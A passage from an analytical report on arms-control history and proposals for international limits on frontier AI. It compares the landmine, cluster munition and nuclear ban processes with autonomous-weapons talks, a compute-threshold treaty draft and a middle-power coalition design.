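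Human Rights Watch and Carpenter expect a strong treaty to stigmatise the worst autonomous weapons even in countries outside it. Minor argues similarly for clear rules by which to judge armies' conduct. The earlier bans only partly support this argument, since countries that did not join showed some restraint in peacetime but much less in a major war.

Carpenter also suggests that the nuclear ban treaty may have influenced the five recognised nuclear powers, which declared in January 2022 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on almost the same sentence in 1985, and Russia began threatening nuclear use within weeks of repeating it. The declaration is therefore weak evidence that the treaty influenced them.

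One objection to negotiating elsewhere is that the states most likely to use autonomous weapons would be absent. Human Rights Watch answers that more than half of the world's cluster munition stockpilers, and two thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Oslo process. This is a strong point about Oslo, whose treaty led 41 governments to destroy stocks, but an autonomous weapons treaty could have a comparable effect only if countries such as France, Germany, Britain and Japan joined. Without them, it would be more like the nuclear ban, whose members had no warheads to give up.

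Human Rights Watch sees an advantage in the nuclear powers' absence from the 2017 nuclear ban talks, because nobody opposed ambitious provisions, but the stronger treaty that resulted has not reduced any arsenal. Minor argues more cautiously that a first treaty does not need every user and producer, but should attract as many as possible of the states that want some autonomy in their weapons and also see value in common standards.

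Human Rights Watch overstates the case when it calls a binding treaty the only adequate answer to the security risks, including an arms race. The group is right that a treaty could ban development and production, while humanitarian law mainly governs use. But a production ban without the United States, Russia and China would restrain only the other competitors. A government that fears falling behind those three might refuse to join for that reason.

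### The risk of a low standard

A weak treaty might also do harm. Governments could cite it as proof that their weapons were acceptable, and later campaigners would have to reopen an agreement that most states considered finished. Blanchard reports that some policymakers oppose modest steps for this reason. This risk applies to autonomous weapons because the text that the experts agreed in September 2026 contains no specific prohibitions.

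Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called that text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, while regretting that it did not fully reflect the group's progress. That assessment makes sense if negotiators can add prohibitions later. In the CCW, Russia or the United States could block these additions. In a standalone process under the Ottawa and Oslo voting rule, the host could include prohibitions in the first draft, and opponents would need two thirds of the votes to remove them.

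So the risk of a low standard is not a good argument for staying in the CCW. One likely product of the CCW is voluntary guidelines, which Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 would legitimise any weapon that complied with them. But moving the talks would not remove the pressure to compromise. To bring in France and Germany, the organisers might have to limit the first tier to weapons that operate completely outside human control. Or they could ban weapons that target people and accept a treaty with fewer military powers. The cluster munition negotiators faced the same trade-off when they accepted Article 21 to keep the support of American allies.

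### Why campaigners stayed for thirteen years

Canada and Norway each started a separate process after one failed review conference. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have now been through three such conferences, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Carpenter explains the longer wait by arguing that they never expected to persuade the states with a veto. They used the CCW to recruit allies, because they could find the diplomats who work on inhumane weapons there. On this view, the years in Geneva were preparation, and failure there would turn governments against the states that had blocked a treaty.

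Carpenter gives several reasons why the preparation took so long. The pandemic kept diplomats and campaigners from meeting informally. The harm from autonomous weapons was still largely speculative, whereas mines had already maimed thousands of people when the campaign against them began. Campaigners also disagreed about whether the main problem was danger to civilians or letting a machine kill anyone.

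The pandemic explains only a few of the thirteen years. The lack of visible harm explains more, though harm is becoming more visible. In May 2025 Minor wrote that, on public evidence, people were still choosing the targets of drones that manufacturers advertised as autonomous. By October 2026 Løvold was citing reports linking civilian deaths in Ukraine to autonomous weapons.

Carpenter also says that Russia, a great power, backed earlier pre-emptive bans. This fits the 1899 Hague conference, which the tsar convened, but not the laser protocol, which was mostly the work of Sweden and the ICRC.

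The CCW's repeated small concessions probably mattered too. After each disappointment, its members agreed to just enough new work to make leaving look premature. They created the expert group in 2016, asked it for "elements" in 2023 and told it to write an instrument in 2026. Campaigners changed their advice accordingly. According to UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, they saw "political leadership" emerging after the 2021 conference and hoped for treaty talks in 2022. Human Rights Watch urged governments to leave in November 2022. By September 2026 it was asking the CCW for a negotiating mandate again. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) appealed for decisive action there four days before the conference opened.

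But the CCW had also offered more talks in 2006, and Norway still left because it had spent the year preparing to leave. The lack of a champion state is therefore the best single explanation for why the autonomous weapons talks have stayed in the CCW so long. After the 2021 conference, Carpenter predicted that governments would meet on a treaty within five years, and outside Geneva. They were back in Geneva within months because no one had invited them to meet elsewhere.

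### Who might host

No government appears to have offered to host separate talks in the days after the conference closed on 21 November 2026. Carpenter had named New Zealand, Austria and Germany as possible leaders. Austria has since done the most to prepare for the role. Its 2024 conference in Vienna was then the largest on autonomous weapons outside the UN. Austria also hosted meetings in the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear processes.

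It is too early to conclude that no government will offer to lead negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty elsewhere. Norway announced its plans for cluster munitions as the 2006 review conference was ending, but Canada waited five months after the 1996 conference before inviting governments to sign a landmine treaty.

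## Frontier AI: the campaigns for limits and two treaty designs

Unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons, advocates of limits on frontier AI have no agreed text to work from and no expert group with a mandate. They have published a series of appeals since 2025, and in autumn 2026 some governments responded with appeals of their own. Researchers have also drafted two treaty designs. One starts with an agreement between the United States and China. The other starts with middle powers, states such as Canada or Brazil that have diplomatic and economic weight but are not great powers, and tries to force the United States and China to follow.

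### What the campaigns demanded

| Appeal | Date | Signatories | Demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | More than 200 prominent figures | An enforceable international agreement on red lines | End of 2026 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Tens of thousands of people | A ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met | None |
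| Staff letter on pacing | July 2026 | About 1,300 people, including leading AI company scientists | American support for international work on ways to pace AI development | None |

In this debate, a red line is something nobody may do with AI or allow an AI system to do. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on such limits and back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Campaigners launched it as the UN General Assembly opened. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), the signatories included ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

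The call names no specific red lines. The campaign's website offered only examples, which the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek listed as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, using weapons to kill people without meaningful human control, conducting mass surveillance, and releasing hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, among others. An agreement on nuclear launch would bind a few governments, but one on hacking agents would have to cover every company that can build them. Vague wording probably made the call easier to sign, as it did for the Oslo Declaration in 2007. But that declaration identified a kind of weapon, and the governments that signed it could negotiate.

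The Statement on Superintelligence targets only superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks, which nobody has built yet. The Future of Life Institute published the statement, whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The ban could therefore end, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty commits its parties "never under any circumstances" to use mines. A treaty would have to restrict the work that leads to superintelligence, since inspectors cannot count or destroy a product that does not exist.

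Support for the statement crosses party lines. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, names Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, among those who called for a prohibition. Miotti also says that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have warned of the danger and want binding limits. Lawmakers can press their governments, as Belgium's parliament did over cluster munitions, but neither Britain nor Canada has adopted a ban as its policy.

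The 2026 appeals came from inside the industry and asked for less than earlier ones. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* reports that at the end of July, scientists from the leading AI companies and many others asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. OpenAI has also proposed an international body that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work falls behind. A week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*, Anthropic had said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good if it were possible.

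By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for slower development, with the support of OpenAI's Sam Altman. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to the Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

These appeals give treaty advocates an advantage that earlier campaigners lacked, because no landmine manufacturer asked governments to restrain the whole industry. But a leading company has a commercial reason to prefer a slowdown that also binds its rivals. A government could also respond to a request for "pacing" with voluntary rules, without ever negotiating a treaty.

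### How governments answered

The July letter was addressed to the US government, which mostly chose voluntary measures. An executive order in June had already set up what Just Security describes as ostensibly voluntary reviews of powerful models before release. At the end of September, Trump brought AI executives to the White House, where they signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called "morally binding". The letter's signatories wanted an international effort, whereas the accord is an agreement among American companies to police themselves.

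The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country, began its first session in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). A separate scientific panel is meant to give all countries the same evidence. Neither body is negotiating a treaty. Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked on the UN's AI advisory report, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that when governments discussed creating an ambitious new institution in 2024, they did not want one and lacked the money for it.

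Guterres asked for more on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common minimum rules for frontier AI and common methods of checking risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he called for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but he did not use that phrase about frontier AI, and a "framework" need not be a treaty.

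Participants at the Barbados summit supported keeping frontier models under human control, but the summit's main product, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips. Mine-affected countries wanted an immediate ban in 1997 because they were already suffering from landmines. Many governments in Barbados, by contrast, were at least as worried about having too little AI as about its risks, so they may not join a treaty that offers them only restrictions.

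Advocates of the Ottawa method got their most promising response from Norway and Finland. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who had started the Oslo process as foreign minister, launched an appeal with the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as the president of the European Commission.

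The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent experts evaluate them. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

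Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, defended the appeal on the radio that evening (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). When the interviewer asked what an appeal changes, he didn't claim that it would change much. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means available, because a few companies in a few countries control the leading research.

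Britain, France and Japan did sign the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) seven weeks later, on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies endorsed it in all. Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also backed the September call. The signatories promised to work on common ways to evaluate frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and warn one another of serious incidents. The companies, which included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, promised to disclose known risks and to maintain the ability to shut down models under their control.

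The declaration could improve safety, particularly if evaluators get the access it describes. But it contains no ban and no commitment to negotiate one. Developers have to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

### The steps of a standalone process

| Step | Landmines and cluster munitions | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
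|---|---|---|
| Champion state | Canada, then Norway | Norway and Finland lead an appeal but have not offered to host treaty talks |
| Core group | Roughly six to twelve governments that divided up the work | 20 governments behind the September call, with no known drafting group |
| Declaration | Committed governments to conclude a ban | Asks UN members to "explore" an institution |
| Date | A signing or completion date within about two years | Only the campaign's end-of-2026 deadline and Guterres's request for a framework within a year |
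| Draft treaty | Written by the core group | Written by researchers |

Støre knows better than almost any other head of government how such a process works, and Norway intends to continue. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that frontier AI safety will be Norway's main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. But in 2007 Norway asked governments to commit to a prohibition by the end of 2008. The September call sets no date and prohibits nothing, so a government can sign it without changing its policies.

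Governments are going to miss the red lines campaign's end-of-2026 deadline, which is less than four weeks away. Campaigners chose that date themselves, whereas Axworthy's deadline worked because Canada would host the signing ceremony and other governments would have to decide whether to attend.

Two other governments, Britain and Canada, might lead. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so his plan would resemble the CCW more than the Oslo process. Canada signed both of the autumn's texts, but BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* notes that in June its prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition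 on AI.

### A treaty that starts with Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone stopped development, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the United States and China to agree first and then bring in everyone else, with benefits for those who join and sanctions if necessary.

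The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. MIRI's *Summary* gives these thresholds:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 10²² operations | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation, and needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
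| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

Each threshold is ten times the previous one, and even the highest is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones above the limit.

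Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same computation, so a limit that is safe now may be too high in a few years. The draft creates a technical body that can update the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director can change them for up to 30 days.

Inspectors would enforce the thresholds by monitoring chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored facility. The technical body would track new chips from the factory and check how each facility uses them. At first its inspectors would need continual physical access. Members could also request inspections at short notice, and the United States and China would use their intelligence services to look for hidden projects.

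The 16-chip limit fits the thresholds reasonably well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves around half of that, so 16 chips would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵. At this rate they would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in two weeks but take about four years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Training with lower-precision arithmetic could halve both times. A small laboratory could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but a single unmonitored cluster is a poor way to reach the prohibited level.

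A cheat would do better to connect many small clusters in different places, so the draft also restricts research on spreading training across sites, on more efficient chips, and on algorithms that would greatly increase general capabilities or reduce the computation they need. These research limits are much harder to verify, because a researcher can work on an algorithm with little equipment. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and national agencies to check them. It would also put parts of an ordinary academic field under government control.

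An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous decision. It would approve short-notice inspections, set budgets and appoint the technical body's director. Each country would therefore have a veto, like those that have blocked so much in the CCW. Neither would be likely to accept such a treaty without a veto, but either could presumably use it to stop the council from finding that it had violated the agreement. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence gathering and its right to withdraw with 12 months' notice. The council could add members later, but middle powers would be joining an agreement that the United States and China control.

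Scher and colleagues believe the design would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025. They acknowledge that the political will did not exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective. They also acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful applications and the American lead, and that inspections might expose secrets. As a modest first step, MIRI suggests a joint promise by the two governments not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Notification of large training runs and joint tests of verification would come later.

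Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI. Don't count them out either* (2026). But Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two governments as moving apart. MIRI argues that governments often lack the will for a policy until an alarming event changes their minds. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) similarly suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, a treaty drafted in advance would save time, although nobody can count on a crisis that frightens governments enough to move them and still leaves them able to act.

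### A treaty that starts without them

The second design, on the website ASI Prevention (ASI means artificial superintelligence), is closer to the Ottawa method because it does not wait for the great powers. Its drafters argue that middle powers can neither win the race to superintelligence nor persuade the leaders to stop. They think each will therefore probably ally with one superpower and hope to keep its independence afterwards, a gamble they call the "Vassal's Wager". They want middle powers to join forces instead and deter the leaders from racing.

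The design complements a verification system such as MIRI's. Members would accept limits and inspections of that kind, and use three instruments against states that refuse:

| Instrument | What members would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trade restrictions | Control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members | From the start |
| Escalating penalties | Tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation | As an outsider crosses successive red lines |
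| Self-defence | Treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to respond | In extreme cases |

The treaty would fix the red lines and the matching penalties in advance, so outsiders would know what penalty each step would bring. Members would act together so that no single member faced all the retaliation. As membership grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too. The drafters hope that one superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over the other, leaving the last holdout isolated.

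Members of the earlier treaties gave up a weapon and relied on stigma to influence countries that did not join. American allies that had banned cluster munitions imposed no real consequences when the United States sent them to Ukraine. The middle-power agreement would require some of the same governments to embargo their main ally over research inside its borders.

Its trade restrictions could have some effect. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, as Miotti notes, and the Dutch government signed both of the autumn's AI texts. A refusal to export the machines would hurt, but slowly, since existing factories and data centres would keep working. Nearly all of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which depends on American protection against China and is unlikely to join an embargo of the United States.

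The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for restricting trade with non-members. The United States and Russia belong to both, so those restrictions have fallen mainly on weaker states. The two treaties are therefore poor evidence that weaker states can restrict trade with the strongest.

The drafters admit that the penalties also have a timing problem. A government that believes it is close to superintelligence, and to permanent superiority over its rivals, might accept a few years of complete isolation to get there. Economic pressure would therefore have to work early, while the danger still seemed remote and voters had the least reason to pay for an embargo.

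### Working out the 20 percent trigger

The drafters recommend that the agreement's restrictions take effect only once its members account for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign to show that they were willing to accept the restrictions, without provoking anyone. The Mine Ban Treaty took effect after 40 ratifications, whatever the size of the states. That made sense for a ban that placed no demands on outsiders, but a treaty that relies on economic pressure needs large members.

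World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, by the International Monetary Fund's estimate, and the UN put world population at about 8.2 billion. Members would therefore need economies worth about $23.4 trillion and about 1.65 billion people. These are rounded results for four groups:

| Group | Share of GDP | Share of population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries in the September 2026 call | 15% | 6% | No |
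| European Union members, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| United States and China | 43% | 21% | Yes |

The second group passes the GDP test easily. The 27 EU members contribute about $21 trillion, Japan and Britain about $4 trillion each, and the other three about $6 trillion together. Adjusting GDP for price differences between countries lowers the group's share, but it stays above 20 percent. But the group's population is about 760 million, less than half of what the second test requires.

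India would add nearly 1.5 billion people, enough to meet the population test. Without India, the group would fall just short even if it recruited Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, so it would also need a country such as Pakistan. The test thus keeps rich countries from starting the agreement alone, but it also gives great influence to India, which did not sign the September call and has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

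The two tests measure GDP and population, not influence over AI. India, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Brazil, Canada and Mexico would pass both with about 22 percent of world GDP and 26 percent of world population, but without the Netherlands they could not stop ASML from selling its machines. A trigger that named a few essential suppliers would make more sense for a treaty that depends on controlling the supply of chips.

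### Retaliation and dependence

Members would share the burden of retaliation only if they stayed together, and the United States or China could pressure them one at a time. Washington could offer one government a trade deal and threaten another with the loss of military protection. It has already pressed its NATO allies to oppose the nuclear ban. The drafters acknowledge this weakness and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

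The drafters' main answer is that leaders who truly fear extinction, or permanent domination by a superpower, would not give in to ordinary threats. That may be right about leaders with those fears, but the September call refers to "serious risks to safety and security", which is a much weaker claim than that a country would not survive without a treaty.

Most middle powers also rely on American chips and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology.

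The June order gives middle powers a reason to want more independence, but it also shows how quickly Washington could punish them. The treaty itself would cause part of the same harm, because members would have to restrict AI services from non-members. If the United States stayed out, businesses in member countries could lose access to American models on the day the agreement took effect.

Other advisers want middle powers to use their position differently. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that they compete at putting frontier AI to good use in their governments and economies. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that allies of the United States bargain with it, because it needs their help against China. Both strategies are easier to justify to voters than an embargo, but they leave decisions about superintelligence to others.

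### The claimed right of self-defence

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers would extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Training an AI model, however dangerous, is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The developer may intend no harm, and experts disagree about whether and when harm would follow.

The drafters' best argument is that a superintelligence might act too fast for any defence, so the last chance to respond would come before an attack. Israel reasoned similarly in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from using it to build a bomb. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

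Writing the right into a treaty would not solve the problem, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the Charter overrides conflicting agreements. Members could promise not to object when one of them used force, but the target would still have a strong claim to be the victim of aggression. The practical difficulty is even greater. The most likely targets, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be hard to believe and very dangerous to carry out.

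MIRI's draft raises some of the same questions. Its Article XII allows narrow cyber or military attacks on projects to build superintelligence, normally after other methods have failed, and the treaty's council would review whether the force was necessary and proportionate. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. But under Chapter VII the Security Council authorises force, whereas Article XII would let states act first and face review later. A member that attacked another member could at least argue that the target had agreed to the rules.

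### Whether anyone would listen

AI policy advisers in the middle powers often doubt that their countries have much influence. In June 2026, experts and policymakers met at the British High Commission in Ottawa under a rule that kept speakers anonymous. BetaKit quotes one policy adviser as saying that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Just Security also says that middle powers have little control over the risk from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Micaelsen's answer on Norwegian radio was more diplomatic but also started from this limited control.

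Axworthy had no power over American, Russian or Chinese landmines either, but Canada and every other government that came to Ottawa could give up their own mines. Few of the governments behind the September call have a frontier AI company to restrain, so most of what they want depends on companies in other countries.

The adviser in Ottawa said that Canada lacked "the right chips" to make such a demand and needed a coalition of middle powers to get them. Another participant, who had recently visited California, reported that employees of the leading AI companies were very concerned about the pace of development, distrusted their own government on the issue, and wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate".

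## Which conditions differ between the cases

The four weapons bans and the two AI campaigns began in very different conditions. This table compares them on six that affect whether the Ottawa method can work:

| Case | Value to owners | Great powers | Definition | Visible victims | Champion state | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Modest; armies had alternatives | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Clear | Perhaps 24,000 a year | Canada | Fact-finding missions by majority vote |
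| Cluster munitions | Moderate; several NATO armies wanted them | The same three stayed out | Difficult; five technical conditions settled it | Hundreds in Lebanon after the 2006 war | Norway | Stocks and duds are easy to recognise |
| Blinding lasers | Low; hardly any in service | United States opposed a ban, then backed it | Fairly clear | Almost none | Sweden, with the ICRC | No inspections |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out | Clear | Survivors of 1945 and of nuclear tests | Austria, with Mexico and others | Possible, but no owner has joined |
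| Autonomous weapons | High and rising | United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty | Difficult; autonomy is a function | Very few confirmed | None outside the CCW | Hard before an attack, sometimes possible afterwards |
| Frontier AI | Very high, and largely civilian | Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call | Measurable, but the measure dates quickly | None from the main danger | None for a treaty | Feasible for large training runs, not for finished models |

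Six cases are too few to show which condition decided each outcome, particularly as some of the conditions tend to occur together. For example, great powers defend a weapon because they value it. The most careful earlier comparison, by Rosert and Sauer in 2020, covered mines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. They examined how campaigners framed each issue, whom they recruited and where governments negotiated, but acknowledged that their method could not rank these factors. Both of the completed campaigns they studied also ended in a ban, so they had no failure to compare with the successes.

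### Military and economic value

*Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) suggests that military value might be the most important difference between autonomous weapons and mines. By the 1990s the major armies had newer ways to protect borders and slow enemy troops, so opposition to a mine ban was fairly weak. In 2017 nobody yet knew how useful autonomous weapons would be, and governments hesitate to give up something that might prove decisive. The paper suggests that such weapons could defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than people and keep working when radio links fail.

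The war in Ukraine has removed some of this uncertainty. A drone that can find its own target is useful against an enemy that jams radio signals. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* describes Ukraine as pushing battlefield AI to counter Russia, and discusses how a country at war should balance ethics against survival. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had to face that question, but they have probably lost the chance to act that early on autonomous weapons.

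A weapon's value also depends on whether the enemy has it. If only one army gives up autonomous drones, it may lose battles, but if both sides give them up, neither gains an advantage. This is why the United States could accept the laser ban, which also protected its own soldiers. But much of frontier AI's value does not come from rivalry. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients benefits whether or not hospitals abroad have it too. A limit on AI would therefore sacrifice benefits even if every country obeyed it. The treaty draft that starts with Washington and Beijing reduces this loss by letting people keep existing models, but they would still lose the benefits of later ones.

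AI also involves much more money than landmines did. Horowitz and Macdonald put world stocks of landmines at about 100 million in the 1990s. At $3 each, the price of a cheap mine, the whole stock would have cost $300 million. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an Nvidia H100, 100,000 processors would cost about $3 billion, or ten times as much as the mines. Many mines cost more than $3, but governments could write off their stocks without much damage to anyone's economy.

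### Great-power opposition

The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear ban treaties, so great-power opposition does not by itself distinguish the successful bans from the others. Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties gave up large stocks, whereas no member of the nuclear ban had warheads.

The cases differ in how many states owned the weapon. Dozens of governments held mines or cluster munitions, so a treaty could change a great deal even if the strongest armies ignored it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none of them joined the treaty banning them.

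Autonomous weapons are closer to mines in this respect than the debate in Geneva suggests. A Reuters report in *The Express Tribune* describes the opponents of binding rules as big arms-producing nations, including the United States, Russia and Israel. But a country does not need a large arms industry to make a drone autonomous. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone used in the July 2026 attack ran on an Nvidia minicomputer available through resale markets. Dozens of governments will probably be able to build or buy such weapons. A treaty without the great powers could restrain many of them if they joined before they came to rely on the technology.

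Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons. Barnett of MIRI, the organisation behind the draft that starts with Washington and Beijing, calls the United States and China the primary actors in AI development. Most other governments have no frontier developer to restrain.

### Defining what to ban

Negotiators could define an anti-personnel mine in a sentence. Autonomy is harder to define because, as Rosert and Sauer argue, it is a function rather than a class of weapon. Engineers can add it to almost any drone, missile or gun. A machine that steers itself may leave the choice of target to a person on one mission and make that choice itself on the next. From the outside, it may look like a remotely piloted weapon. Some systems already worked this way when Rosert and Sauer wrote. They name the Harpy, a munition that circles an area until it finds something to attack.

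Rosert and Sauer think this also makes autonomous weapons harder to stigmatise, since campaigners need a clear line between the weapon they condemn and those they accept. They advised campaigners to demand a rule that people must control the use of force, instead of a ban on a category of weapons. Most treaty supporters have since moved in that direction with the two-tier approach.

This approach solves much of the definition problem but only some of the stigma problem. Anyone can photograph the remains of a cluster munition and show that an army used one, but a photograph cannot show that a commander had too little control over a drone. Journalists would need the drone's software, its orders or a witness before they could accuse anyone.

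Horowitz and Macdonald also expected that autonomous weapons would almost certainly have to be defined before they could be banned, because they could take so many forms. With mines, governments had agreed on a ban first and worked out the definition later. Some guided munitions arguably choose a target after launch, but Britain counted only systems with advanced cognitive abilities as autonomous weapons. The prediction has held up so far. In September 2026 the CCW's experts agreed on a general description of the weapon but not on any prohibition. Horowitz and Macdonald also warned that the phrase "meaningful human control" would only move the argument to the word "meaningful", and governments still disagree about how much control is enough.

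A treaty on frontier AI can set a numerical limit, such as 10²⁴ operations on any training run, which is more precise than any proposed definition of autonomy. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not cover. A computation threshold might therefore need revision within months, whereas the definition of an anti-personnel mine has lasted since 1997.

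### Visible victims

In 2017 Horowitz and Macdonald could point to no casualties from autonomous weapons, and in 2020 Rosert and Sauer found neither pictures of victims nor data showing a global crisis. Both statements are now out of date. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage.

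CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. It reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel.

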